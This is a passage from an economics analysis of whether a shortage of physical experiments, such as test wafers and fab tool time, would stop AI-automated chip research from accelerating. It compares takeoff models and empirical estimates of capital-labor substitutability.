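The boundary between cognitive labor and experiments depends on what counts as cognitive. The *Takeoff speeds report* defines cognitive tasks as any part of a job that someone could do remotely or that takes place in the human brain. A plumber's cognitive tasks include looking at the leak, choosing a plan, and deciding from second to second how to move. By that definition, a technician who loads wafers into an etch tool also does mostly cognitive work, and only the movement itself is physical. The illustrative s of 0.6 is instead based on counting the pay of people who run tools and handle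 wafers as spending on experiments.

Davidson's definition overstates what AI can do if no robot can carry out the movements the AI chooses. A reviewer of his report points out in *Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* that the model in effect represents a shortage of robots by a larger capital share. This correctly lowers the limit on research input, but it treats the shortage as permanent, because a fixed capital share would not fall when better robots allowed AI to replace the technician's manual work as well.

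### How tight the capital limit is

The *Takeoff speeds report* estimates that, with capital and technology fixed, unlimited cognitive labor would raise GDP only about fourfold. Davidson puts labor's share of world GDP, s, at about half. With s = 0.5, the ceiling formula, (1−s)^(1/ρ), gives a fourfold limit when ρ = −0.5, which corresponds to an elasticity of substitution (σ) of about 0.67.

Chip research should have a higher limit. The model's values make GDP depend much more heavily on physical infrastructure than research does. They are based on a thought experiment in which billions of copies of the smartest people run as software at 100 times normal speed, and on the judgment that these copies could speed up research a great deal but, with today's technology, could do far less to supply people with goods and services.

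This is a reasonable argument about research in general, but it treats mathematics, software and semiconductor processes alike. It also leaves the height of the ceiling very uncertain. With s = 0.6, any ρ between −0.66 and zero gives a ceiling above four. The thought experiment is consistent with both a ρ of −0.4, which gives a ceiling of 9.9, and a ρ of −0.15, which gives one of about 450.

The choice of function matters even before AI can do every task. A CES function with ρ below zero gives a slower takeoff than Cobb-Douglas, because equipment (such as that used in experiments) and the tasks people still do limit research more.

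*Takeoff speed report, reviewer questions* also criticizes the sensitivity analysis for changing one parameter at a time while holding the others at their defaults. The reviewer asked for the average effect of each parameter over many values of the others, and for the combined effects of pairs of parameters. For example, lowering the capital share from 0.5 to 0.3 raises the ceiling from 2 to 3.3 when ρ = −1, but from 16 to 123 when ρ = −0.25. The capital share could therefore look trivial or decisive depending on the default value of ρ.

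The reviewer also suggested starting the model in 2012 and comparing its output with the next ten years of AI progress. That would be a useful check on the model as a whole, but a weak test of the capital limit, because AI did little of the thinking in chip research during those years.

Capital in the model also grows as the economy invests, which raises the ceiling on the pace of chip research at any given time. If the capital available to hardware research rises by 5 percent a year, the ceiling doubles in about 14 years. If AI makes the economy grow so fast that this capital rises by 20 percent a year, the ceiling doubles in less than four years.

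The model's weak point is that it treats capital as a single stock, divided between research and the production of goods. Chip researchers need specific resources, such as etch tools, electron microscopes and time in a working fab. An economy could build many data centers and power plants without adding many of these resources. If research equipment grows more slowly than capital as a whole, the model raises the ceiling too quickly.

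### Chip progress driven by spending alone

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a later model from a research institute that also helped to program Davidson's. It covers similar ground but also works out how much an economy should invest in AI at each point in time. A hypothetical planner divides output between consumption, chips, other capital, and research on hardware and software. The equation for hardware research, in the notation used here, is

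(dH/dt)/H = θ·I^λ·H^(−β)

This is the idea production function from the previous section, written as a percentage growth rate, with I, the money spent on hardware research, in place of F. It has no separate physical input and no σ, so doubling the budget has the same effect whether the money goes to engineers, AI systems or wafers.

Replacing F with spending has two opposing effects. First, experiments never become scarce as the budget grows, because in the model, spending a hundred times as much buys a hundred times as many researchers, wafers and tools at today's prices.

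Second, in the equation, cheaper cognitive labor speeds up chip research only if the budget also rises. If AI did all the cognitive work for free and the budget stayed the same, progress would continue at the same rate. In the CES example with s = 0.6 and ρ = −0.4, by contrast, free cognitive labor would raise research input 9.9-fold even with no extra experiments. In *GATE*, AI speeds up chip research indirectly, by making the economy richer and research more worth funding.

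Epoch AI argues that total spending becomes a more suitable measure as research relies less on human labor. It suggests lowering λ for those who expect human researchers to be a bottleneck. A user could do the same for wafers, but a lower λ can't reproduce a ceiling. In the CES example, a hundredfold increase in thinking raises research input 5.8-fold, which a constant exponent of 0.38 would match. With that exponent, a tenfold increase in thinking gives 2.4 times the research input, compared with 3.1 in the example, and a thousandfold increase gives 14 times, compared with 7.9. The constant exponent therefore understates the benefit of early automation and overstates the benefit of later automation.

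The model restricts hardware in other ways, including an upper limit on chip quality. As chips approach this limit, the growth rate of their quality falls in proportion to the orders of magnitude of improvement that remain. If the best possible chips are a million times as good as today's, the growth rate halves once chips are a thousand times as good, in addition to any slowdown from β. This limit differs from a shortage of experiments, which slows improvement even when chips are still far from the best possible.

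Chip production is also restricted, because expanding the world's stock of computing power twice as fast costs more than twice as much. Epoch AI favors values that make the cost rise faster than the square of the speed, partly because a fab takes about 1.6 to 2.2 years to build and bring into production. It also assumes that about 30 percent of the stock is lost each year to failures and obsolescence. Unlike better software, which improves the whole stock at once, better chip technology improves only newly made chips.

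*GATE* adds a cost for quickly building fabs that make chips for customers, but not for quickly expanding the fabs and tools that researchers use. In the model, a sudden tenfold increase in the research budget therefore buys ten times as much research immediately. In practice, much of that research would need time on the same kinds of tools as chip production, from the same few suppliers.

### A model without chip research

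*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) studies the loop in which AI improves its own algorithms. In its basic model, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds further improvements. The amount of computing power stays fixed, and the model does not include the design of better chips. The paper lists hardware among the research sectors that future versions should add.

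The model represents physical inputs as chips that AI researchers use. It has experimental compute, the computing power for testing ideas about algorithms, instead of test wafers. In a version that includes the wider economy, this compute can grow, and an economy with 1 percent more output adds 1 percent more computing power in each period through investment alone.

Cunningham and colleagues use local elasticities, the percentage response to a small change at a particular time, rather than assuming a value for σ. They consider it unclear what function combines human researchers, AI and experimental compute, because that depends on how much research gains from greater intelligence. The responsiveness η is a local elasticity, and one can infer it from spending shares without knowing the shape of the whole function.

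Cunningham and colleagues then calculate whether progress in AI software currently speeds itself up. It does if the product of three numbers is greater than 1: the return to research effort (about 1), the response of AI capabilities to better algorithms (about 6.5 on their scale), and the response of research effort to AI capabilities. The third number must therefore be greater than about 0.15, which means that one extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale based on many AI tests, would have to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Engineers at the AI company Anthropic reported a fourfold speedup from AI. Spread over the 16 points by which models had improved, this is only 9 percent per point, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is too high. Two of them describe the calibration as very loose and a first draft in a note published by METR, an organization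 that evaluates AI systems.

Anyone adding chip research to this framework could also start from present spending shares without choosing a σ. But the result would hold only for the present mix of inputs, because η changes with the mix. Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the experimental compute, or both. Asking chip companies the same questions, with wafers and tool time in place of compute, would give a fair idea of their present η. The answers would be much less useful for estimating σ, because doubling cognitive labor has almost the same effect with or without a ceiling.

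Cunningham and colleagues also show how progress can stall even when research has plenty of every input. Suppose overall efficiency depends on two algorithms whose computing costs add up, and AI can improve only the first. If each accounts for half the cost at the start, making the first infinitely efficient only doubles overall efficiency. They call the resulting temporary acceleration a growth spurt. Chips could have a similar spurt if AI quickly improved their design, which a computer can check, while manufacturing processes improved slowly. The other two models use a single number for chip quality, so they can't represent design and manufacturing improving at different rates.

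### Estimated and chosen parameters

Of the three models, only Davidson's includes an elasticity of substitution (σ) between cognitive work and physical inputs in hardware research, and he set it by judgment. The returns to hardware research have a firmer basis, since there is some evidence from past spending and chip improvements. *R&D Capital and the Idea Production Function* (Growiec, McAdam and Mućk, 2023) shows that such a σ can be estimated from data. Using American patent applications from 1968 to 2019 to measure research output, the paper finds an elasticity of 0.7 to 0.8 between research capital and research labor. This figure covers the whole economy, so it can't simply replace Davidson's value for chips.

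| Model or study | Physical input to hardware research | Can that input grow? | σ between thinking and physical input | Parameters based on data | Parameters chosen by judgment |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model | Physical capital | Yes, through investment | Below one | Returns to hardware research | σ between cognitive work and capital |
| *GATE* | None; only total spending | Not applicable; spending can grow | None | Loss of computing power each year; time to build a fab | Any cut in λ to represent bottlenecks; highest possible chip quality |
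| Cunningham and colleagues | None; no hardware research | Not applicable; compute for AI experiments can grow with the economy | None | Response of AI capabilities to computing power | Growth of computing power in proportion to output |
| Growiec and colleagues | Not a hardware model; research capital in the whole US economy | Yes, in the historical data | 0.7 to 0.8 | σ between research capital and research labor | None for hardware research |

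## When scarce experiments stop the chip feedback loop from accelerating

Automating the thinking in chip research could make chips improve several times as fast as today without the pace continuing to rise. For the pace to keep rising, each doubling of chip quality must supply enough extra AI labor to make the next doubling take less time. The best-known estimates suggest that chip research easily meets this condition, but that result depends on the assumption that extra thinking never becomes less useful, however far it outgrows the supply of experiments.

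### Forethought's estimate

Forethought bases its estimate on the returns parameter r. In the past, each doubling of all the inputs to hardware research produced roughly five doublings of computation per dollar, so r is about 5. But AI would directly increase only the cognitive inputs. Forethought puts their share at 60 percent, so it multiplies 5 by 0.6 to get 3. It doubles this to 6 because better chips let developers train more capable AI models as well as run more copies of them. Finally, it lowers the figure to 4 because it expects returns to decline as chips get closer to physical limits.

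Any figure above 1 means acceleration, so 4 leaves a wide margin. But Forethought gives the chip technology loop only about a 65 percent chance of sustaining accelerating progress by itself, which implies considerable doubt about the 4. It gives the software loop about 50 percent and the loop in which robots build chip factories about 80 percent. It gives software and chip technology together 75 percent, and all three loops 90 percent. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they don't account for human obstacles such as regulation.

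The drop in r from 5 to 3 accounts for experiments by multiplying r by a fixed share of 60 percent, which is correct only under Cobb-Douglas. If σ is below one, the responsiveness η starts at 60 percent and falls as cognitive labor grows.

### The acceleration threshold

Suppose that AI does all the cognitive labor in chip research, and that AI software and the number of chips stay fixed. Chips that are 1 percent better then supply 1 percent more cognitive labor, which raises research input by η percent. In the idea production function, this raises the growth rate of chip quality by λ·η percent. But better chips also make further ideas harder to find, which lowers the growth rate by β percent. The growth rate therefore rises only if λ·η is greater than β. Dividing both sides by β gives the condition for acceleration:

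η·r > 1

Cunningham and colleagues use a general form of this rule, in which they multiply the elasticities along a feedback loop to get its strength, and add the strengths of loops that affect the same technology.

With r = 5, the chip loop accelerates as long as η is above 0.2. Under Cobb-Douglas with a 60 percent cognitive share, η·r is always 3, and the equation gives infinite chip quality at a finite date. Nobody expects this to happen. Ord (2026) explains in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that people who use such equations believe the equations could describe a long stretch of progress before some limit takes over. Ord adds that this kind of growth is possible only if the time for one trip around the loop shrinks toward zero. The condition above ignores that time because it treats every improvement in chips as adding to AI labor immediately.

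### Bottlenecks from human work

Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, study an economy with several research sectors, where progress in one makes research in the others more productive. They call growth explosive if its percentage rate keeps rising. Two kinds of feedback can produce this in their model: technological feedback between sectors, and economic feedback, in which higher output pays for more research.

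The calculation for hardware also uses returns of 5, so hardware research would become explosive by itself once AI had automated 20 percent of its tasks, since 0.2 times 5 is 1. The threshold is lower when other sectors also contribute. In a simple simulation based on trends in AI progress, automating all software research and 5 percent of research in other sectors leads to infinite growth within six years.

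The 20 percent figure depends on Cobb-Douglas too. The four economists acknowledge in *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, a World Commerce Review column about the work, that this assumption rules out bottlenecks from tasks that only people can do. They consider such bottlenecks an important feature of the economics of AI. With σ below one, output becomes less responsive to AI workers as their number grows, and the growth that AI causes trails off. *Bridging Distant Ideas* (2026) traces this argument through several earlier papers, including work by Jones and Tonetti, in which the hardest tasks to improve hold back everything else. It presents Davidson and colleagues as the exception, because growth in their model can become explosive despite bottlenecks if automation advances fast enough.

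Suppose σ between research tasks is 0.5, AI can do half the tasks, and AI and people supply equal amounts of labor. One percent more AI labor then adds 0.5 percent to research, so η is 0.5. If AI labor grows tenfold but AI still can't do the other half of the tasks, η falls to 0.09. With r = 5, η·r drops from 2.5 to 0.45, and the loop no longer accelerates. But if AI has meanwhile learned to do 90 percent of the tasks, η is 0.89 and η·r is about 4.5. These are original calculations using the kind of task model that Tadepalli applies to AI software.

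Tadepalli also works out how fast automation has to raise the limit set by the tasks that only people can do. Tadepalli uses an elasticity of 0.61 between tasks, which means that halving the share of tasks only people can do raises the limit almost sixfold. For progress to accelerate indefinitely, both this limit and the supply of AI labor must more than double each time cumulative research doubles. The central estimates are that the limit doubles 3.45 times and AI labor 1.07 times for each doubling of cumulative research. Because 1.07 is close to 1, progress accelerates indefinitely in only 49 percent of Tadepalli's simulations. The model doesn't cover shortages of computing power for experiments.

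Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, accept that fast automation could in principle overcome human bottlenecks in software and hardware. They add that nobody has data on which tasks will remain hard to automate or how much those tasks would hold back progress.

Even if all the cognitive tasks were automated, chip research would still be short of wafers. The basic model of Davidson and colleagues does not capture this shortage because it includes no conventional capital in research, so human work is its only bottleneck.

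They also present a variant that includes capital, such as lab equipment. Explosive growth requires less automation in this variant than in the basic model, and they attribute this to the accumulation of capital. The number of people is fixed, but a richer economy builds more equipment, so equipment becomes part of the feedback. If equipment accounts for 40 percent of research and grows along with the economy, only the remaining 60 percent depends on the supply of people.

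In the variant, as in the Full Takeoff Model, research equipment grows with the rest of the economy's capital, an assumption that may be too optimistic for chips. The variant therefore doesn't cover the case where cognitive labor is abundant, σ is below one, and experiments stay scarce.

### Fixed experiments

The calculations for this case in the rest of this section are original. They assume r = 5, s = 0.6, fixed AI software and a fixed number of chips. Experiments stay at E = 1, and AI initially supplies as much cognitive labor as chip research uses today. After that, cognitive labor grows in proportion to chip quality.

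Acceleration ends when η has fallen to 1/r. Setting the formula for η equal to 1/r and solving for C gives

C = [(r−1)·s/(1−s)]^(−1/ρ)

With r = 5 and s = 0.6, the bracket is 4 × 1.5 = 6. At ρ = −0.4 the exponent is 2.5, so the loop stops accelerating when cognitive labor has grown 6^2.5, or 88-fold. Research input is then 5.7 times today's level, a little over half its ceiling of 9.9 times.

| Substitution parameter ρ | Cognitive labor when acceleration ends | Research input at that point | Fastest growth rate, as a multiple of the starting rate | Improvement in chips by the time growth is back to the starting rate |
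|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.25 | 1,296-fold | 16 | 3.8 | about 65 million-fold |
| −0.4 | 88-fold | 5.7 | 2.3 | about 77,000-fold |
| −1 | 6-fold | 2 | 1.4 | about 90-fold |

The fourth column assumes that research teams don't duplicate each other's work (λ = 1). With λ = 0.5, the middle value falls from 2.3 to 1.5.

η·r starts at 3 in every row, far above the threshold, but with ρ = −0.4 the growth rate never rises much above twice its starting value. Starting above the threshold is therefore weak evidence of how fast chips will eventually improve. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) makes a similar point about AI software, where the plausibility of explosive progress depends heavily on the elasticity of substitution between cognitive labor and computing power for research.

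After the peak, progress slows only gradually. With ρ = −0.4, chips still improve faster than at the start until they are about 77,000 times as good. If one doubling at the starting rate takes one unit of time, a hundredfold improvement takes 3.9 units, compared with 6.6 if the rate never changed. Under Cobb-Douglas it takes 3.0 units, and chip quality becomes infinite after 3.6. The two assumptions give fairly similar histories up to a hundredfold improvement and completely different ones soon afterward.

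The result is sensitive to r. At ρ = −0.4, acceleration ends after a 16-fold increase in cognitive labor if r is 3, and after less than a 3-fold increase if r is 2.

#### Physical limits

Chips may reach other limits before a shortage of experiments matters. Forethought estimates that chip technology could improve about a hundredfold within the current paradigm, and about a millionfold in total if it approaches Landauer's limit, a physical constraint on the energy efficiency of ordinary computation. In these calculations, chips improve by the same multiple as cognitive labor. With ρ = −0.25, the loop would still be accelerating when the current paradigm reached its limit. With ρ = −0.4, the shortage of experiments would end the acceleration at nearly the same point as the paradigm's limit, and with ρ = −1 it would do so while most of the possible improvement remained.

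Below a crossover σ of about 0.72, experiments stop the acceleration before chips have improved a hundredfold. For a millionfold improvement, the crossover is about 0.89. Both figures assume that r stays at 5 up to the limit. If returns decline earlier, as Forethought expects, acceleration ends sooner in every case.

#### More capable models and more abundant labor

Forethought's doubling of the returns, from 3 to 6, assumes that better chips add more to cognitive labor than the calculations above allow. One way to model this is to let cognitive labor grow with the square of chip quality. If r is also lowered to 3.3, the starting value of η·r, doubled for the stronger link, matches Forethought's 4. At ρ = −0.4, acceleration now ends when cognitive labor has grown 211-fold instead of 88-fold, but chips have improved only about 15-fold by then. The stronger link makes cognitive labor abundant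 sooner, so acceleration ends after less progress in chips.

The initial supply of AI labor has a similar effect. Chan and colleagues calculate that, once AI matches expert researchers at running costs like today's, the computing power of a single leading developer could sustain the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers, whereas such companies now employ thousands. Suppose chip research received a hundred times its present cognitive labor as soon as AI could do the work. With ρ = −0.4, η would start at 0.19 and η·r would be just below 1. With λ = 1, the rate of chip progress would jump to 5.8 times its previous level, then slowly decline and never accelerate again.

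Scarce experiments are more likely to stop the chip feedback loop from accelerating if AI software improves first. In one scenario that Forethought finds fairly plausible, a software explosion improves AI about a thousandfold before it slows down, and the hardware loops follow later. If that meant a thousand times as much cognitive labor for chip research, η·r would be only about 0.4, which is below the loop's threshold. Research input would be 7.9 times today's level, close to its ceiling, so better chips would add little to it. Chip progress would not necessarily be slow, even with the loop below its threshold.

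### Growing experiments

A permanently fixed supply of experiments is an extreme case. Suppose instead that the supply of wafers, masks and tool time grows by 5 percent a year for reasons that have nothing to do with AI. Cognitive labor eventually grows much faster than that, so experiments become the only input that matters, and research input also grows by 5 percent a year. Chip quality then grows r times as fast, or by about 25 percent a year. In general, with σ below one,

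long-run growth of chip quality = r × growth of E

More or better AI can't change this rate unless it changes r or the growth of experiments. Each additional percentage point of growth in experiments adds five points to growth in chip quality, so if experiments grow at a steady rate, chip quality does too, without accelerating.

In the past, chip quality grew about r times as fast as total research input. If experiments now grow as fast as total research input did then, chip quality will eventually return to its old percentage growth rate. Chips would still be permanently better than they would have been without AI.

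The permanent gain could be very large. At ρ = −0.4, research input ends up 9.9 times as high as it would have been if thinking had grown no faster than experiments. With r = 5, this raises chip quality by a factor of 9.9^5, or about 94,000, which is most of the improvement that Forethought thinks physics allows. At ρ = −1, the gain in chip quality is about a hundredfold. Growth also returns slowly to its old rate. With λ = 1 and experiments growing by 5 percent a year, the last part of the adjustment has a half-life of about 14 years. If thinking and experiments are only mild complements, chips might therefore approach physical limits before their growth rate returned to normal.

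Trammell finds the same kind of dependence on a different scarce input, the technology for dividing research among many workers and combining their results. If this technology improves at least as fast as the supply of research effort, the usual condition for an explosion still holds. If it improves more slowly than research effort but faster than the technology under study, the explosion still happens but takes longer. If it improves only fast enough to support ordinary exponential growth, automation may raise the growth rate without making it rise indefinitely. Chip research with a steadily growing supply of wafers would be in this last case, however well its AI workers coordinated.

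### When experiments respond to better chips

The supply of experiments may itself depend on chip progress. Better chips can make the economy richer, raise the profits that pay for new research fabs, and provide the AI labor that designs measurement tools. Let φ (phi) be the percentage by which experimental capacity rises when chips become 1 percent better, through all these routes together. There are now two loops, one through thinking and one through experiments. Since one percent more experiments adds 1−η percent to research input, the condition for acceleration becomes

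r·[η + (1−η)·φ] > 1

As thinking becomes abundant, η approaches zero and the condition becomes r·φ > 1. With r = 5, φ must be greater than 0.2, so each doubling of chip quality must bring at least 15 percent more experimental capacity.

Chip companies have met a similar requirement before. If r is 5, total research input grew by about 15 percent for each past doubling of chip quality. But those doublings took years, which gave sales time to grow and fund the research. If AI shortened a doubling to six months, toolmakers would have to add 15 percent to the world's research capacity in those six months, and again in the next six months or less. The chip feedback loop can keep accelerating only if toolmakers speed up too.

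*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that if physical experiments are the bottleneck, there will be very strong incentives to invest in physical capital and run more of them. It also argues that companies could devote the equivalent of millions of years of human research to designing the most useful experiments and analyzing the results. Better design and analysis would raise the value of each wafer but not the number of wafers.

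A strong incentive doesn't guarantee a fast response. The forum post *Why AGI may not significantly accelerate chip manufacturing* puts ASML's output at about 65 extreme ultraviolet machines a year, with lead times of 12 to 18 months. It argues that even if AI did all the engineering and planning, ASML would still depend on specialized suppliers and slow physical work such as grinding optics, unless humanoid robots became available. The post is about manufacturing, and a research fab needs far fewer machines than the whole industry. But researchers working on the most advanced processes need the same machines from the same supplier, so they compete for them with commercial fabs.

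Robots would change this calculation more than better chip designs would. In Forethought's chip production loop, robots build and run the factories, including their machines and infrastructure. Twice as many robots can build roughly twice as much, so experimental capacity could grow with the number of robots. Forethought thinks this loop is more likely to accelerate than the other two, but expects AI to automate it last. Chan and colleagues leave hardware out of their main analysis partly because hardware improvements typically depend on manufacturing and construction cycles that last years.

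Scarce experiments therefore permanently limit acceleration if σ stays below one and φ stays below 1/r. In that case, chip progress may jump when AI takes over the thinking and accelerate for a while, but its growth rate eventually depends on how fast people and machines add experimental capacity. If φ is above 1/r, scarcity only delays the acceleration until there are enough new tools.

The delay could still be long. World Commerce Review's column notes that when the feedback is only slightly stronger than the threshold, explosive growth can take many decades to show its effects. Forethought describes a gradual scenario in which the software and chip technology loops are too weak to accelerate on their own. AI progress continues at about its 2020 to 2024 pace while robots take over more of chip production, and only later becomes extremely fast, with doubling times of months or less. An industry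 with plentiful AI researchers and slowly growing fab capacity would fit that description, and for several years it could be hard to distinguish from one in which experiments had permanently capped progress.

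## Estimates of substitutability from factories and AI laboratories

Many of the values of σ in forecasts of AI progress come from research on capital and labor, mostly in ordinary production. According to Tadepalli, calibrated models of AI-driven growth that set the elasticity between tasks at 0.5 to 0.67 draw on this research. Agreement among these models isn't independent confirmation, because they rely on the same kind of evidence. Two studies of AI research are more relevant because they estimate substitution between researchers and the computing power they use. Their results range from almost no substitution to very easy substitution.

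### Machines and workers in American factories

In *Micro Data and Macro Technology*, Oberfield and Raval (2021) estimate that σ between capital and labor in US manufacturing is between 0.5 and 0.7 and has declined slightly since 1970. In their 2014 working paper, they estimated it at about 0.7, with no decline. A σ of 0.7 corresponds to a ρ of about −0.4, the value that Forethought's sixfold limit on AI software progress is based on.

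σ is hard to measure because prices and technology change together. If factories use more machines per worker than they did thirty years ago, wages may have risen relative to the price of machines, or engineers may have invented machines that need fewer operators. Oberfield and Raval cite a 1978 proof that a history of output, inputs and marginal products (what one more unit of each input adds) can't separate the two explanations. To estimate σ, economists therefore need price differences unrelated to technology.

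Oberfield and Raval estimate σ from differences in local wages. The US Census of Manufactures covers more than 180,000 plants every five years, and plants in some areas pay much more for similar workers than plants in others. These differences last for decades, so plants have had time to adapt to them. Oberfield and Raval assume that machines cost the same everywhere, because they can be moved around the country. They then compare the ratio of capital costs to the wage bill at plants in the same industry but in different areas. If σ is 0.5, a plant where wages are 10 percent higher uses about 5 percent more capital per worker. Since wages differ by more than capital per worker, the plant's capital costs are about 5 percent lower relative to its wage bill. Under Cobb-Douglas, this ratio would not depend on the local wage.

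This comparison gives a σ of 0.3 to 0.5 for individual plants. Areas with high wages might also have more skilled workers or different technology, which would push the estimate toward one. As a check, Oberfield and Raval predicted local wages from factors that shouldn't affect a plant's technology, such as climate, which affects wages because people accept lower pay in pleasant places. The estimates stayed between about 0.3 and 0.6.

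An industry can substitute more easily than its plants can. When wages rise, plants with many machines per worker gain a cost advantage and take sales from the others. In simplified form,

industry σ = (1−χ) × plant σ + χ × scale response

The weight χ (chi) measures how much plants differ in their use of capital, and the scale response measures how strongly a plant's size reacts to its costs. In 1987, the average plant σ was 0.43, χ was about 0.1 and the scale response was 2.9, which gives an industry σ of 0.68. Shifts between industries raised σ for all manufacturing to 0.72. By 2007, σ for all manufacturing had fallen to 0.54, and about half of the decline came from customers becoming less willing to switch between plants' products.

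This effect could also occur in chip research. Process development needs many more wafers than chip design, so if cognitive labor became cheap, companies could shift effort from process development to design. The σ for chip research as a whole would then be higher than in any one laboratory, and a study of a single manufacturing step would not capture the difference.

Oberfield and Raval also consider what happens if higher wages lead engineers to invent different machines. In their model, a σ that starts below one moves closer to one but doesn't pass it. This agrees with Chad Jones's hypothesis that σ is closer to one in the long run.

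### Correcting for publication bias

Other studies of capital and labor have produced many elasticities of substitution near one, the Cobb-Douglas case. Gechert, Havranek and colleagues (2021), in *Measuring Capital-Labor Substitution*, collected 3,186 estimates from 121 studies and found a mean of 0.9 with each study weighted equally. They then looked for publication bias, the tendency of researchers and journals to report results selectively.

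Gechert and colleagues tested for publication bias using the standard error, which measures how imprecise an estimate is. Without bias, imprecise estimates of σ should be high and low about equally often. If researchers mainly publish positive and statistically significant results, imprecise estimates must be large to qualify, so estimates with larger standard errors tend to be larger. They found this pattern, and correcting for it lowered the mean estimate to 0.5.

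Giving more weight to studies with better methods lowered the estimate of σ further, from 0.5 to 0.3, with a 95 percent confidence interval that extends up to 0.6. Gechert and colleagues concede that "better" is subjective. Preferring studies that compare industries rather than countries, and that use information about companies' demand for capital as well as for labor, is enough to reach 0.3. Without those preferences, the estimate remains 0.5. The choice between the two estimates matters because, with s = 0.6, the ceiling on research input is 2.5 at σ = 0.5 and only about 1.5 at σ = 0.3.

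### From machine operators to test wafers

A welding robot can replace a factory worker because it makes the same weld. Analysis can replace a test wafer only if known physics and earlier measurements are enough to predict the test's result, and engineers often can't tell in advance whether they are. This suggests that σ is lower for chip research than for factories.

Substitutability may also be higher in chip research than in factories. Process engineers try about a hundred recipes out of potentially trillions, so better choices could save many wafers. On an assembly line, thinking harder about which car to build next doesn't reduce the number of welds in each car.

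Manufacturing statistics also group inputs differently from a model of chip research. In the statistics, a fab technician's pay counts as labor and an etch tool as capital, but both are experimental inputs in the model. The computers that run process simulations are capital in the statistics but part of cognitive labor in the model. A factory σ of 0.7 therefore describes substitution between different groups of inputs than the model's σ does, and in a different kind of work.

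Growiec and colleagues' estimate of 0.7 to 0.8 is more relevant because it concerns research, but it averages over fields as different as software and drug development.

### Researchers and computing power at four AI companies

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, by the economists Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu, estimates σ for AI research. The inputs are cognitive labor and research compute, the computing power that AI companies use for experiments. The data consist of 27 observations, each for one company in one year, and cover OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024.

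Whitfill and Wu assume that each company gets its research done at the lowest cost, so that its mix of inputs depends on their relative price:

ln(K/C) = σ·ln(w/p) + constant

K is research compute, C is cognitive labor, w is the wage and p is the price of compute. The estimates compare each company with itself over time, which removes the effect of any lasting differences between companies.

The estimated σ is 2.58, with a standard error of 0.34, or 0.66 by a simulation-based method. This means that when the price of compute halved relative to wages, companies used about six times as much compute per employee. If this reflects how AI research works, thinking and compute are good substitutes, and a fixed supply of compute does not limit how far progress can go.

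The data on AI laboratories are much weaker than those on factories. The staff numbers don't separate researchers from other employees. Whitfill and Wu took some wages from financial statements and estimated others from job postings and salary websites. The figures for research compute are the weakest. According to a news report, OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024. Whitfill and Wu apply that ratio to every company in every year.

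Another problem is that much of the variation in prices comes from compute becoming cheaper over time, while AI technology was also changing. Oberfield and Raval used local wages to avoid this problem. Whitfill and Wu repeated their own analysis with wages predicted from general pay levels near each company and estimated σ at 2.77, but this check is weaker with four companies than with thousands of plants.

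Other checks make the high value look less reliable. With only data from 2020 onward, σ falls to 1.49 with a standard error of 0.67, so it could easily be one or less. When Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently, it falls to 0.89 with a standard error of 0.10. They describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, even though this last estimate is below one and the high value is above it.

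### Counting experiments instead of computation

Whitfill and Wu also tried a version in which the second input is the number of experiments that a company can run at close to the size of its leading models. As those models grow, an experiment of this kind takes more compute. The number of near-frontier experiments is

E = x·K/M

M is the compute used to train the company's models, and x measures how much researchers can learn from smaller runs. When research and training compute are equal, the company can run only one experiment if every experiment must be full size. If experiments a thousandth of that size are just as informative, x is 1,000 and the company can run a thousand of them.

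One such experiment costs p·M/x. Replacing compute and its price in the earlier equation with experiments and their price, and then solving for K/C, gives

ln(K/C) = σ·ln(w/p) + (1−σ)·ln M + constant

At σ = 1, M drops out and the two versions are the same. At σ = 0, compute per researcher rises in proportion to model size, regardless of prices.

This equation gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ, with a standard error of 0.18, or 0.42 when the standard error is calculated by simulation. σ can't be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra researchers would contribute nothing without more near-frontier experiments. The checks give values between −0.77 and 0.13. If the larger standard error is correct, however, the main estimate is also compatible with a σ of up to about 0.7.

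The same events can support opposite conclusions about substitutability. Suppose wages rise tenfold relative to the price of compute, and a company responds by using a hundred times as much compute per researcher. This implies a σ of 2. Now suppose the company's leading models also need a hundred times as much compute to train. The company can run only as many near-frontier experiments per researcher as before, and each one costs ten times as much relative to a researcher's pay. The ratio of experiments to researchers stayed the same despite a tenfold change in their relative price, so σ is zero.

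Whitfill and Wu give an argument against the version that counts computation. If that version were correct, adding training compute to the equation shouldn't change the estimate of σ, but the estimate drops from 2.58 to −0.10.

This argument is weaker than it looks because research compute in the data is, by construction, always a third of training compute, so M appears on both sides of the equation. M would therefore explain much of the variation in compute per researcher even if the number of experiments were irrelevant.

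The near-zero estimate is also less reliable because it assumes that research compute is always a third of training compute, which means the number of near-frontier experiments never changes. Whitfill and Wu warn that this version could be "badly wrong" if the true ratio changed a lot. Better data on research compute might support either version.

### Which version resembles chip research

In chip research, too, a relevant experiment tends to become more expensive over time. A complete test wafer for a new manufacturing process usually goes through more steps and more expensive tools than one for the previous generation, so a company that keeps the same research fab can run fewer complete experiments with each generation. This is a reason to count experiments rather than tool-hours or dollars.

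But the cost of a test wafer rises far more slowly than the cost of training a leading AI model. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (Besiroglu, Emery-Xu and Thompson, 2022) cites a doubling of compute for such models about every six months. The two ways of counting should therefore give closer results for chips than for AI.

Chip researchers can also run cheaper experiments. Intel's engineers tested new insulators in simple capacitors before they built transistors, much as AI researchers try ideas on small models. A capacitor test can show that a material leaks current, but not that it will work in a complete manufacturing process. The value of x therefore varies with the question, and is probably lowest late in development, when engineers need to know how hundreds of steps interact.

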